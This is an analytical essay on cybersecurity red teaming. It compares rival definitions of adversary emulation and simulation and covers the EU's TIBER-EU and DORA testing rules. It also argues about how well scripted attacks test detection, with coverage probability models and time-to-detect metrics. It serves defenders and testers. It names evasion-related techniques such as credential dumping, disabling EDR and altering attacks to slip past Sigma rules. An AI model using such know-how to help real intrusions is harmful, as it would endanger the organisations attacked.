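One reply to Roth is that real attackers also use whatever works. They need not repeat their past methods, and Mudge says that "all good offensive actors" borrow what works from others. The reply is right when a method works because of a weakness in the client's network. The passwords in the code-sharing system would have helped any intruder who reached them, so Mandiant's client had good reason to remove them whether or not APT29 had ever searched such a system.

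A red team's success is weaker evidence of what real attackers could do when its method depends on something particular to the team. A firm may have spent a year developing a private way past one security product, which most criminals may be unable to do. Red teams and criminals also have different incentives. A criminal who finds one company difficult can try another, but a red team has to get into the company that hired it. Shank and Nahorney argue that clients often treat a failed break-in as a sign of a poor red team, which pushes red teams to get in however they can. They also suggest that red teams like dumping credentials partly because it gives them something tangible to put in a report. Real attackers may already have all the access they need without doing this.

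The reply doesn't address the complaint about the single path, and NVISO largely concedes that point. Its red team lead agrees that fixing one path reduces exposure very little, but argues that a successful attack can shock managers into paying for wider improvements. He also agrees with Dominic Chell, another red teamer who answered Roth, that these exercises aren't meant to provide breadth and that purple teaming provides it better. *On Better Red Teaming* proposes trying many variations of each technique separately, then combining some into complete attacks with a few deliberate mistakes for the analysts to find.

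How much Roth's criticism matters depends on the client. BC Security's *Survivorship Bias in Threat Emulation* criticises relying on reported threats but accepts that repeating them is enough for many organisations with less mature defences. SpecterOps likewise suggests that organisations still building basic monitoring may get more from a penetration test or a purple team exercise. It recommends red teaming to those that have already dealt with their common, easily exploited weaknesses.

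## Conflicting uses of the two terms, and tests that mix them

A client that knows which kind of test it needs can't specify it just by asking for an "adversary simulation". One supplier might deliver an open-ended attack and another a fixed sequence of steps, because security firms and regulators define the term differently.

### Rival definitions

In 2020 the red team lead at NVISO proposed that emulation should mean copying a known attacker, and simulation should mean choosing methods freely, whether from the team's own experience or from the techniques most popular worldwide. He had heard people use both words for the same tests, and a colleague who teaches the subject had told him that "adversary emulation" was the correct term. He based his distinction on the dictionary, which defines emulating as behaving as someone else does and simulating as producing something that looks real but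 isn't. He expected some readers to disagree, and wondered in passing whether anyone needed the distinction.

Raphael Mudge's early post for Cobalt Strike gives "adversary simulation" nearly the opposite meaning. He wrote that the term had no standard definition, and that he had heard people use "threat emulation", "purple teaming" and "attack simulation" for roughly the same idea. The exercise he described is cooperative, starts with the attacker already inside, and sometimes follows a storyboard. The steps might come from a real intrusion, an earlier red-team attack, or a meeting where staff work out a plausible threat. The operators don't have to find a new attack path. Mudge expected them to do that in a "full scope assessment", in which a skilled team breaks in, stays in the network and steals information. NVISO's "adversary simulation" is much closer to this assessment than to Mudge's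 exercise of the same name.

Mudge illustrated the difference with lateral movement, when an intruder spreads from one computer to others. A penetration tester might use a ready-made module from Metasploit, a common attack tool, and a red team member might use the programs already on the machine. An operator imitating a state-backed group might instead plant a backdoor in a way that investigators had seen before, using a Golden Ticket, a forged login ticket that gives access across a Windows network. Only this last approach is emulation in NVISO's vocabulary, but Mudge called it simulating a target adversary.

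SCYTHE's *The Difference Between Cybersecurity Simulation vs Cybersecurity Emulation* (updated April 2026) uses "simulation" to mean the scripted tests run by breach and attack simulation (BAS) products. These products automatically perform a known technique, check whether a particular security control reacts, and record the result. SCYTHE accepts that this is useful for confirming that a detection rule still works after a configuration change, but objects that it tests the technology and leaves out the people. SCYTHE reserves "adversary emulation" for attacks that link techniques together, adapt to the defences and pursue a goal.

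This only half reverses NVISO's definitions, since SCYTHE's emulation still uses the techniques of named attackers. The two firms disagree about which kind of attacker may improvise. SCYTHE also has a commercial interest in the distinction, because it sells an emulation platform and wants customers to move on from older BAS products. The features it lists only partly support its case. Customers can choose from more than 1,400 prepared campaigns or build a new one within hours, so they can quickly change the script between tests, but this doesn't show that an attack changes course while it is running.

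By NVISO's definitions, a breach and attack simulation (BAS) product performs threat emulation, despite its name, when it runs a known group's techniques in order. If it checks unrelated techniques one at a time, it isn't imitating anyone and is closer to a set of Atomic Red Team tests.

Official documents are no more consistent. ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European guide to testing financial firms with intelligence about their likely attackers, uses the term "simulated threat actor" for the attacker that red teams describe in each scenario. ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), dated the same month, refers to the "emulated attack". The framework also uses "emulate" for a scenario in which the testers invent new methods, which NVISO would call simulation. MFSA's *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), a study by Malta's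 financial regulator, covers Hong Kong's "intelligence-led cyber attack simulation testing" and Singapore's "Adversarial Attack Simulation Exercise". Both tests are called simulations, and both use threat intelligence to design the attack.

### Four questions to ask of any test

A client can avoid the argument over names by asking the supplier four questions:

1. Where do the techniques come from?
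2. May the attacker deviate from the plan?
3. Do the defenders know about the test?
4. Do the two sides share information while it is running?

The techniques may come from one group's record, from several groups, from a vendor's library or from the red team's own ideas. Even a careful emulation usually has more than one source. In *Becoming a Dark Knight*, Self and Esprit (2023) explained how their team at MITRE prepared to imitate Blind Eagle, a group that targets Colombia, Ecuador, Chile and Spain. They cited published reports for each of the plan's five steps. For process hollowing, in which malware replaces the code of a legitimate program in memory, they compared a common method with Blind Eagle's and found that the two used different Windows functions. Where the reports left gaps, they considered the group's other campaigns and the open-source tools it used, and the intelligence analysts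 made the final decisions. A client could reasonably ask which steps are based on a report and which on the planners' judgement.

How far a red team may deviate from the plan also varies. It may be allowed to replace one command with another, switch to a different technique, or abandon the planned route and look for a new one. Replacing a command leaves the plan largely intact, and MITRE's planners permitted it in their APT3 plan. A red team that can choose a new route is no longer tied to what the known attacker did.

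NVISO puts the defenders' knowledge and the sharing of information on a single scale, from a hidden red team to full cooperation. These are better treated as separate questions, because a SOC can know that an attack is coming this month without learning which machines the red team has reached. The question about sharing covers only the test itself, because a debriefing afterwards is common and doesn't help to tell one kind of exercise from another.

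The table applies the questions to the rival definitions.

| Term | Source of techniques | May the attacker deviate? | Do the defenders know? | Do the sides share information during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adversary emulation" (NVISO) | One known attacker | Only within that attacker's known behaviour | Only in a purple team exercise | Little or none, except in a purple team exercise |
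| "Adversary simulation" (NVISO) | Anything that works on the client's systems | Yes | Only in a purple team exercise | Little or none, except in a purple team exercise |
| "Adversary simulation" (Cobalt Strike) | A real intrusion, an earlier red-team attack or an agreed scenario | Little, if there is a storyboard | Sometimes | Sometimes, otherwise only in the debriefing |
| "Simulation" (SCYTHE) | A library of known techniques | No | Not specified | Not specified |
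| "Adversary emulation" (SCYTHE) | Named attackers | Yes, by SCYTHE's description | Not specified | Yes, if both teams use the platform together |

Rows that use the term "adversary simulation" differ on both the source of the techniques and the freedom to deviate. A contract that contains only the term does not settle either point.

### Hard cases

A red team that runs the OilRig plan without telling the SOC is still carrying out a threat emulation, because secrecy has no effect on where the techniques came from. (Whether such a test shows that analysts can notice the unexpected is a separate dispute.)

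A bank could do the reverse by telling its SOC analysts that a red team will attack within the next two weeks and letting the red team use any method it likes. This adversary simulation may well uncover a route that nobody at the bank had considered. However, the bank shouldn't take the analysts' response speed as typical, since they had notice. The exercise is purple teaming only if the red team also tells the analysts what it is doing.

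A red team can also repeat an earlier simulation step by step. The original team chose its own route, but the replay follows a fixed sequence, as an emulation plan does. Strictly speaking, the replay isn't threat emulation, because it copies a red team rather than a real attacker.

The replay also poses a practical difficulty, because the blue team already has the red team's indicators from the debriefing and might catch the replay just by searching for them. Cobalt Strike's early post therefore calls for tools that can run the same scenario with new indicators or small twists. If the red team changes the file names and addresses but keeps the steps, the client can see whether its defenders have learned to recognise the behaviour.

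An AI agent that varies a known playbook is harder to classify, because the answer depends on when it makes the changes and how large they are. SCYTHE advertises a feature that turns a plain-language objective into a multi-stage attack path. If a tester approves that path and the software runs it unchanged, the attack is still scripted, even though AI helped write the script.

Changes the agent makes during the attack are a different matter. When a defence blocks one PowerShell command, the agent might get the same information with another, much as Choi and colleagues' system rewrote commands that failed. I would still count this as emulation because the technique stays the same. But if the agent is allowed to drop the technique, or to head for a different server because it has found an easier way in, it is running a simulation, even if it started from a known playbook.

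The client can control this by setting limits on what the agent may change and keeping a log of every departure from the playbook. The log also makes the test partly repeatable, because a tester can rerun the agent's steps, although the agent might take different steps on a second attempt.

### TIBER-EU and the EU's compulsory tests

The EU's tests of financial firms under TIBER-EU ("Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming") combine both kinds of attack by design. Firms have taken voluntary TIBER tests since May 2018, according to the MFSA, and the ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022) reports more than 75 tests by August 2022.

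The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires many large firms to run tests of this type. They must do so at least once every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a site that covers financial regulation. The European Commission modelled its detailed testing rules on TIBER-EU, and the ECB revised TIBER-EU to match them. If TIBER-EU still conflicts with DORA or the Commission's rules, DORA and those rules take precedence, according to the guide for the large banks the ECB supervises (ECB, 2025).

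A test has three phases. During preparation, the firm chooses which critical functions to test, such as payments, and sets "flags", the targets that the red team tries to reach. The testing phase begins with research into likely attackers, for which the ECB allows about four to six weeks. The red team then spends two or three weeks on its plan and at least 12 weeks on the attack. In the closure phase, the red and blue teams write their reports, go through the attack together and hold a purple team exercise, all within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

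NVISO's *What’s new for TIBER-EU?* (2025) points out that the 2018 version of the framework did not specify how many scenarios a test should have. A test now needs at least three, each running from the break-in to the final goal. Together, they must include attempts to disrupt a service, corrupt data and expose confidential information.

At most one scenario may depart from the known threats, so in a test with three scenarios, at least two must start from intelligence about real threats. The ECB calls this optional scenario "scenario-X". Under the European Commission's rules, it can involve a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat", and the ECB suggests methods that nobody has seen yet but that experts expect in the future. If the firm didn't choose a scenario-X at the start, it can convert one of the other scenarios during the attack, provided that the red team and the authority's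 test manager agree.

Before the 2025 revision, NVISO classified TIBER tests as mostly emulation and scenario-X as closer to simulation. That still fairly describes where the techniques come from, but it accounts less well for the red team's freedom to deviate. The ECB writes that the scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook" and expects the red team to find another way to the flag when it meets an obstacle. The red team also prepares alternatives for each stage and combines techniques from several relevant attackers. A scenario based on known attackers can become a simulation if a planned step fails.

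Scenario-X still limits the red team's freedom, because the team must include it in a written plan, and both the control team and the authority must approve the plan and any later changes. A red team could even follow a detailed script of newly invented techniques, in which case the blue team would face unfamiliar methods from an attacker who doesn't improvise.

In a hypothetical example, a bank tests three scenarios. A ransomware group tries to stop its payments, a criminal group tries to alter its account records, and a scenario-X attacker tries to steal customer data with a new method. The blue team detects the first two attacks and misses the third. Reporting only that the team detected two of three attacks would hide that it missed the only unfamiliar one. The bank should report each scenario separately and note where the red team departed from its plan.

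It should also check which functions the red team attacked. NVISO noticed that the Commission's rules require scenarios for every critical function in scope, whereas the ECB lets the shortlist omit some. The two are compatible if the Commission's requirement applies to the longer list of proposed scenarios, from which the firm then selects, and the wording supports that reading. A function can therefore be in scope without being attacked. The authority's attestation, which certifies that the test followed the rules, must list any such functions.

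### When the blue team finds out

The blue team does not know about a TIBER test when it begins, but may find out later. If analysts detect the red team, the control team can explain the activity with a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or tell the red team to pause until suspicion fades. The ECB's purple teaming guidance warns that red teams often make the mistake of resuming with the methods the blue team has just detected.

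The control team may propose "limited purple teaming" if the test cannot safely continue in secret, for example because real attackers have struck at the same time or the blue team has called the police. The European Commission treats limited purple teaming as a last resort, and the authority must approve it beforehand.

One form is "catch-and-release", which is useful when the blue team keeps detecting the red team near the end of a test. The blue team learns that a test is under way and gets a direct channel to the red team. When analysts find something suspicious in an agreed part of the network, they ask whether it belongs to the test. If it does, they can release the blocked account or computer, and the red team carries on.

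Catch-and-release changes the answers to two of the four questions partway through the test, because the defenders then know about the test and the two sides share information. The time still counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a test with eight weeks of covert attack and four of limited purple teaming would meet the requirement. The firm's summary report must mention the purple teaming and the reasons for it. The attestation must give the length of the attack phase in days, but the ECB's list of its minimum contents doesn't include whether the blue team knew about the test for part of that time. Anyone who wants to use the results as evidence of unprompted detection therefore needs the summary report.

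The purple team exercise in the closure phase is compulsory. In February 2025 NVISO thought it unclear whether limited purple teaming during the attack could replace this exercise. The European Commission's rules contain no such exception, and the ECB describes the exercise as a fixed element of the test. The red team and the defenders can discuss routes that the red team didn't take, or use live systems to try a scenario that the red team couldn't finish. By then the defenders know about the attack and have read the red team's report, so a bank that counted detections from this exercise in its covert results would overstate how much its SOC noticed unaided.

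## The argument that only unscripted attacks test detection of the unexpected

Threat emulation repeats documented attacks, so some practitioners doubt that it can show whether defenders would notice an attack they did not expect. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Defenders write their detection rules from catalogues of known attacker behaviour, such as ATT&CK.
2. Threat emulation takes its attacks from the same catalogues.
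3. A good result therefore shows only that the defenders are ready for what they had already prepared for.
4. An unexpected attack lies outside that preparation.
5. So only a test in which the red team may leave the catalogue can show whether the defenders would notice an unexpected attack.

Much of this argument is right, but its conclusion is too broad. An attack can be unexpected in several ways, and a scripted test can reproduce some of them.

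### Rules and attacks from the same catalogue

There is good evidence that defenders work from catalogues. Virkud, Inam and colleagues report in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that intrusion detection on laptops and servers still relies largely on rules, although vendors are adding machine learning. Each rule is a search that an analyst has written to match a known behaviour. One of their examples looks for wevtutil.exe, a Windows program that manages event logs, running with the option that clears a log. Like nearly all rules in endpoint detection products, it is labelled with the matching ATT&CK technique.

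Official guidance encourages the habit. *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, from the Western Australian government's WA SOC, refers readers who want to build detections to Sigma, a large public collection of rules. Red teams use ATT&CK too. Al-Sada and colleagues sorted more than fifty studies that draw on it, and their categories included emulating attackers and looking for gaps in defences.

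Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. SCYTHE has published a testing pipeline that pairs each Sigma rule with an emulation, and its staff checked by hand that the emulation's command triggers the rule. Even a perfect score gives no information about attacks that nobody has written a rule for, because the pipeline starts from the rules.

The overlap can also arise less obviously. In the system built by Frydman and colleagues, the language model that proposes a defence first reads the record of the attack that will be used to score that defence, so its proposals could be fitted to that attack's particular steps. The researchers reduce this risk by allowing only general controls. A blue team runs a similar risk if it fixes its misses and then repeats the same emulation, as the invented company did when it went from 36 detections out of 40 to all 40. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *Decoding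 the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* that in some laboratory tests the defenders know the attack beforehand and can adjust their settings to suit it.

However, defenders may not have prepared for a technique even if it is in the catalogue. Virkud and colleagues compared the rules of three commercial products in October 2022 and found that each covered only 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. When they left out rules the vendors rated as low or medium risk, coverage fell to about 25%. For 53 techniques, none of the three products had a rule. No rule could detect some of these, because they take place outside the victim's network or look too much like ordinary work.

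A red team can therefore stay inside the catalogue and still use a method for which the blue team has no rule. If an analyst recognises the attack anyway, perhaps because a server is sending data at a strange hour, the emulation shows that the defenders can notice something they had not prepared for. New releases of ATT&CK regularly add such methods, though the red team has to try them before the blue team writes rules for them. Catalogued methods are still a biased sample, because the methods that nobody has discovered are probably harder to notice.

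Preparation can also fail without anyone knowing. A practitioner writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. Those logs don't contain hashes, so the search could not have found anything. A scripted attack would have exposed the problem, as in MITRE's "net view" example. The third step of the argument is fair when an emulation goes well and the blue team had working rules for the techniques used.

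### What a coverage figure leaves unknown

Suppose that 30% of the attacks on a company use methods that no catalogue lists, and that the company detects 90% of the others. If *u* is the share of unlisted attacks that it detects, then

overall detection = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × *u*

The listed attacks contribute 63 percentage points to overall detection, which is therefore between 63%, if the company misses every unlisted attack, and 93%, if it detects them all. Emulating more listed attacks can make the 90% estimate more certain, but it provides no information about *u*. Even a perfect score on listed attacks would only raise the range to 70–100%.

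The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the attacks are unlisted. The 30% figure is hypothetical, and nobody can measure the real share because some unlisted attacks stay undiscovered.

A company might narrow the range by assuming that its analysts notice unlisted methods as often as they notice listed methods for which they have no rule. If they notice 40% of those, *u* would be 0.4 and overall detection 75%. This estimate is only as good as the assumption, which is probably optimistic for the reason given above. An adversary simulation can provide direct evidence about *u* only if the red team uses unlisted methods, and that evidence applies only to that team's methods.

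The formula also treats every attack as wholly listed or wholly unlisted, but most intrusions mix the two. The flaws that Syndis found in Apple's software were new, but an intruder who uses them to get into a Mac still has to look around, collect credentials and reach other machines. *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), a blog post by the security specialist David Bianco, treats each phase of an attack as another opportunity to detect it. In an attack of six steps, one might be new and invisible while the defenders have a 90% chance of detecting each of the other five. If those chances are independent, the whole attack goes undetected with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 attempts.

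On those figures, a single new method hardly helps the attacker. The argument needs something stronger than novelty to make unscripted attacks special.

### Rules that detect behaviour

A good detection rule may recognise an attack that its writer never saw. This is a more direct objection to the fourth step, that the defenders' preparation does not cover an unexpected attack.

People usually explain this with Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, which ranks the clues defenders can look for by how much trouble detecting and blocking them causes an attacker. The table lists its levels from the top down.

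| Clue | Example | What the attacker must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| TTPs | Logging in with a stolen password hash | Learn a different way of working |
| Tools | A particular backdoor or password cracker | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Network and host artifacts | An odd browser name that a scanning tool sends to websites | Work out what gave the tool away and change it |
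| Domain names | The name of a server the attacker controls | Register another name |
| IP addresses | The numerical address of that server | Switch to another address |
| File hashes | The fingerprint of a malicious file | Change a single bit of the file |

A rule at the bottom detects only the exact file it was written for. A rule at the top, such as one that uses Windows logs to recognise logins with stolen password hashes, could detect step 8 of the OilRig plan whichever tool the red team used, even if the tool was written after the rule.

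*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes how to build such rules. The defender first looks for a "spanning set" of signs that appear however an attacker carries out the technique. For instance, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can create a scheduled task through PowerShell, the Registry, a command-line program or an XML file. A rule that matches something all four methods have in common will also catch a fifth method that shares it. To that extent, preparing for known attacks also prepares defenders for unknown ones.

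The drawback is false alarms, because administrators create scheduled tasks too. Defenders respond by adding exceptions for legitimate use, which an attacker may be able to exploit to avoid detection. Adams and colleagues recommend basing exceptions only on details that attackers can't easily alter. They admit that defenders will sometimes have to trade resistance to evasion against accuracy. They leave attacks that use a system's own legitimate tools for later work.

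Many rules in use are lower on the pyramid than their labels suggest. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) examined whether simple changes to an attack could evade each of 292 Sigma rules while achieving the same result. The researchers could fully evade 110 rules and partly evade another 19, or 44% in total. They also checked that the altered attacks did not trigger other Sigma rules. The study doesn't show how commercial products would have fared, but it is strong evidence against assuming that a rule written for a technique covers its variants.

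### Varying a known attack

A single test can't show whether a company's rule detects one particular tool or the behavior that several tools share. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) demonstrates this with two tools that list which users are connected to a Windows computer. Both call the same Windows function, but one is a PowerShell script and the other runs inside an attack tool without PowerShell. *Part 13* compares a rule that searches PowerShell's logs for the name of the script's function with a rule that searches for the request both tools send. Both rules detect the script, but only the rule for the request detects the other tool.

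SpecterOps's remedy is to perform the same behaviour in several ways. If two versions trigger two different detection rules, it advises assuming that each rule is specific to the tool that triggered it, because a third version might escape both.

Threat emulation suits this work well because a red team does not have to repeat a technique in exactly the same form. SpecterOps considers red-team exercises "non-ideal" for measuring coverage, because a red team that needs a list of users will pick one tool and move on. Here a scripted test shows more than an unscripted one about how defenders would cope with an unfamiliar variant.

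In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) proposes measuring "implementation coverage" in such tests, meaning the share of the known, materially different ways of performing a technique that a set of rules can detect. If there are eight ways and the rules detect two, the technique scores 2/8, although many organisations would colour it green on a chart of their ATT&CK coverage. In the round of MITRE's product evaluations that imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, Shen and colleagues found that AhnLab's product raised alarms for some files that PowerShell downloaded but recorded nothing when PowerShell downloaded others from the same address.

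Another vendor in that round, CrowdStrike, claimed to have detected all 20 steps. According to Shen and colleagues, those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. The product did not record 22 of these and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm, so it raised alarms for 64, or 37%. An attacker who was free to choose could have used any of the 110 that raised no alarm.

Varied emulation still has limits. Feffer's eight implementations come from ATT&CK and Red Canary's Atomic Red Team tests, so all of them were already known. A single rule that detects all eight will probably detect a ninth that works in a similar way, but it may not detect an attacker who uses a different technique to reach the same goal.

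Bianco's pyramid predicts this response, because detecting an attacker's TTPs forces the attacker to learn new ones or give up. A capable and patient group might learn new ones. An emulation can test which level of the pyramid a detection rule targets, but because it follows a script, it can't test how an attacker would react to the rule.

### Surprise about timing, target and method

"Unexpected" can mean that the defenders didn't know when an attack would come, which systems it would go for, or how it would work.

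A scripted attack can still surprise defenders with its timing. A red team can begin the OilRig plan on a Sunday night without telling the SOC, and the client will learn whether anyone reads the alert, wakes a manager and disables the right account. NVISO points out that a covert exercise can assess the blue team's response procedures, but an open purple team exercise cannot.

A published plan becomes less surprising once an analyst recognises it and looks up the remaining steps. A red team can make this harder by changing the file names and addresses, or by writing its own plan from reports on the group it is emulating.

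An emulation can include some targets that the SOC doesn't expect. For example, a bank whose analysts watch the payment system closely could run a scripted attack against a small subsidiary they rarely think about. But the planners have to choose the target beforehand, so the exercise can't uncover one that they overlooked, such as the passwords in the code-sharing system of Mandiant's client.

The method can be unfamiliar to different degrees: it may be a new variant of a technique the defenders know, a listed technique for which they have no rule, or something that no catalogue contains. Emulation can test the first two. The third requires somebody to invent a method, but the red team can still script it, as in a scenario-X. Inventing a method is different from changing course during an attack, but the argument treats both as leaving the catalogue.

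### An attacker who knows the gaps

An attacker's choice of methods can matter far more than whether those methods are new. Suppose an attack needs six steps, and the defenders detect 90% of the ways of performing each one. An attacker who picks a way at random has a 10% chance of going unnoticed at each step. If the steps are independent, the whole attack goes unnoticed with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

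Now suppose that the attacker has five ways of performing each step and knows which ones the defenders miss. If each way has an independent 10% chance of being a gap, the probability that at least one of the five is a gap is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The attacker needs a gap at all six steps:

(1 − 0.9⁵)⁶ ≈ 0.5%

With 20 ways per step, the chance of finding a gap at any one step rises to about 88%, and the attack succeeds unseen about 46% of the time.

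Coverage is 90% in all three cases, so a reader of a test report cannot tell from that figure whether an attacker's chance is one in a million or nearly one in two.

These results depend on assumptions that real networks violate, some in the attacker's favour and some in the defenders'.

Extra options are useless to an attacker who doesn't know where the gaps are, because the chance stays at one in a million however many options there are. Attackers can acquire some of this knowledge. Virkud and colleagues note that Splunk and Elastic, two of the companies they studied, publish their rules openly, and an attacker could also buy a security product and practise against it. The three products' rules tended to concentrate on the same techniques, so an attacker might guess some gaps without knowing which product the victim uses. It is much harder to learn from outside which rules a company has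 switched off, or which alerts its analysts have stopped reading.

**Independent steps.** One event can hide all six steps at once. If an attacker has even a 1% chance of disabling every sensor before anyone notices, the chance of going undetected is at least 1%, ten thousand times the original estimate of one in a million. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* describes an intrusion in which the ransomware group CACTUS disabled two different EDR products at different sites of the same victim. The investigators recovered because one site had kept detailed Windows logs on its central login servers, a source separate from the EDR software.

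**Independent options.** If all 20 ways of performing a step leave the same trace, one good rule catches them all, and without that rule all 20 go undetected. Having 20 options instead of one then gains the attacker nothing, and the chance falls back to one in a million. The best argument for rules near the top of the pyramid is that they take away the attacker's choice, even though they may leave the coverage figure at 90%.

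The calculation assumes that **one detected step is enough** for the defenders to recognise the attack. Shen and colleagues found that many security products wait for suspicious events to accumulate before they block anything. In each of the two longer attacks they examined closely, 21 of 22 products stopped the attacker at some point. Only 12 of 22 did so in a test with two isolated steps, although those steps were also stealthier. The next table gives the attacker's chance of success if the defenders react only to the second step they detect.

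| Attacker | Defenders react to one detected step | Defenders react only to a second |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.0001% | 0.0055% |
| Knows the gaps, 5 ways per step | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Knows the gaps, 20 ways per step | 46% | 84% |

**Equal coverage at every step.** *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) counted the kinds of data that ATT&CK recommends for detecting techniques seen in attacks on hospitals and other health organisations. Techniques for stealing data averaged 5.0 kinds each, while those for scouting the victim beforehand averaged 0.67. Defenders who detect few early techniques may still catch most attacks, but late. If they detected only half the methods at each of the first three steps, an attacker choosing methods at random would get through all three unseen 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they detected 90%. An attacker who got that far might be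 close to the data.

Real attackers don't choose techniques at random, even when they know nothing about the defences. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) found that only 44 of the 188 techniques then in the catalogue were each used by at least 10% of the attackers it recorded, and that certain techniques tended to appear together. Defenders who concentrate on the common techniques will detect ordinary attackers more often than their overall coverage suggests. An attacker who wants to evade these defenders can use the other 144, which are also in the catalogue.

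### Which version of "only" survives

A defender could reply that emulation is enough to find an informed attacker's route. An attack with six steps and 20 options for each could take 64 million forms, but a red team can test the 120 options one at a time and see whether every step has a gap. This is a good use of emulation because it would reveal many open routes with less effort than waiting for a red team to find them by chance.

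It works on a map of the defences as they were when each test ran. During a real intrusion, the defenders change those defences by disabling an account, isolating a server or watching a part of the network they had ignored. An attacker who notices may abandon the planned route. Whether the defenders then find the new route depends on what each side has just done, and separate tests of 120 options don't include that interaction.

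Planners can add branches to a script, for instance by telling the red team to use a second stolen account if the blue team disables the first. This tests one plausible reaction, but the planners must foresee the blue team's move and choose the reply in advance, so the red team still can't exploit a mistake that nobody predicted. If the red team is allowed to choose its own reply, the test becomes an adversary simulation.

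Simulation also has weaknesses as a test of the unexpected. The red team may use only popular techniques, and it follows a single path, which Florian Roth complained about. Using only popular techniques matters less than it seems. The attacker who gained so much in the calculation chose familiar techniques because the defenders missed them, and a red team can do the same without inventing anything.

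A more serious limitation is that each exercise follows a single path. A red team that fails hasn't shown that every path was closed, and one exercise is little evidence of how often the defenders would succeed. SpecterOps's varied tests are better for finding out how much a particular detection rule covers.

The claim that only unscripted attacks test detection of the unexpected is therefore false in general. An emulation run without notice can test how defenders handle unexpected timing, a well-chosen one can test how they handle some unexpected targets, and a varied one can test whether they detect unfamiliar versions of known methods. The claim does hold for testing defenders against an attacker who watches what they do and chooses the next move in response. Even an adversary simulation tests this only if the red team has to make such a choice. If the red team meets no resistance and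 reaches its goal directly, it has exposed a serious weakness, but its client still doesn't know how the blue team would handle an intruder who changes course.

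## Measuring time to detect and time to mitigate

A blue team that catches an intruder within an hour does far better than one that catches the same intruder after they have stolen the customer database. Testers therefore record how quickly the defenders act as well as what they notice. From here on, time to detect runs from the attacker's first action in scope to the moment the defenders recognise an attack. Time to mitigate runs from that recognition until the attacker can do no further harm. Time to objective runs from the first action in scope until the attacker reaches the goal set for the test.

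Security firms also use these names, or similar ones, for other intervals, so a figure such as "detected in five hours" means little unless the reader knows which events mark the start and end of the interval.

### Where each clock starts and stops

In a hypothetical test, the red team's goal is to copy customer records from a company's server. The table shows how many hours after the first email each event happened.

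| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The red team emails a malicious file to an employee |
| 3 | The employee opens it, and the red team installs a backdoor on the laptop |
| 4 | The red team dumps passwords, and the laptop logs it |
| 5 | An alert about the passwords reaches the SOC |
| 9 | An analyst investigates and recognises an attack |
| 10 | The SOC declares an incident |
| 11 | The SOC isolates the laptop |
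| 12 | The red team, using a stolen password, copies the records from the server |
| 14 | The SOC cuts off the red team's last working access |
| 60 | The SOC finds and removes the last dormant backdoor |

The first action in scope is the first thing the red team does to the client's systems or staff, which here is sending the email. Looking up employees' names on public websites doesn't count, because the defenders had no chance to see it. Orchilles (2021), writing for SCYTHE, times the objective from the first foothold and treats the time needed to get in as a separate measure of the red team. By his definition, the red team took 9 hours to reach its goal instead of 12.

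An assumed breach leaves out the hours before the first foothold. If the company had handed the red team the laptop at hour 3, an analyst who recognised the attack at the same moment would have a time to detect of 6 hours. The time would be shorter only because it excluded the three hours in which someone might have reported the email. The gap can be much larger. Mandiant's red team spent weeks on failed phishing before it got into its client's network, so starting the clock at the first email would add those weeks to the result. Testers can record both the first action and the first foothold, and compare only times measured from the same starting point.

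The end point for time to detect is just as open to choice, because "detected" is as ambiguous here as in a coverage figure. Orchilles counts an attacker's behaviour as detected once a person or an automated process acts on the alert. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, updated in February 2026, measures from the action that should have triggered the alert, rather than from the start of the attack, until responders receive a usable alert. In the example, the password dumping at hour 4 should have raised an alert and did so at hour 5, so the time to detect is one hour. This is a good way to find slow or broken sensors, but it leaves out the four hours that passed before an analyst understood the alert.

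The end of mitigation can be defined in several ways. Isolating the laptop at hour 11 looked like success to the SOC, but the red team still had a password that worked on the server and could do further harm until hour 14. Adobe uses "containment" for the point at which the attacker can do no further harm, and "eviction" for the removal of every backdoor and foothold, which took until hour 60. It gives two starting points for measuring eviction, the first alert and the moment the attacker first installs a means of keeping access. Here, they give 55 and 57 hours respectively. In an intrusion that raised no alert for a month, the two figures would differ by a month.

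These choices produce very different figures for the same defenders on the same day.

| Interval | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Foothold (3) | Log entry (4) | 1 hour |
| Detection | First action (0) | Alert (5) | 5 hours |
| Detection | First action (0) | Recognition (9) | 9 hours |
| Detection | First action (0) | Declared incident (10) | 10 hours |
| Mitigation | Declared incident (10) | One laptop isolated (11) | 1 hour |
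| Mitigation | Recognition (9) | Attacker contained (14) | 5 hours |
| Mitigation | Alert (5) | Attacker removed (60) | 55 hours |

Vendors' published results vary for the same reason. In 2024 MITRE tested companies that monitor their customers' networks. According to Palo Alto Networks (2024), MITRE calculated mean time to detect from when the testers carried out an attack step to when the company sent its customer the first relevant email. MITRE used emails because nobody could alter their timestamps. SentinelOne, another participant, reports 47 minutes under MITRE's method and 3.3 minutes under its own, which stops when the software first notifies one of SentinelOne's analysts. Both figures may be accurate, but the longer one is more useful to a customer who wants to know how soon the company will contact them.

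Automatic defences can contain an attack before anyone recognises it, which makes the time to mitigate negative. If software had isolated every affected machine and account at hour 5, and analysts had recognised the attack at hour 9, the time to mitigate would be minus four hours. In that case, it makes more sense to report that the defences contained the attack after 5 hours and that the analysts recognised it after 9.

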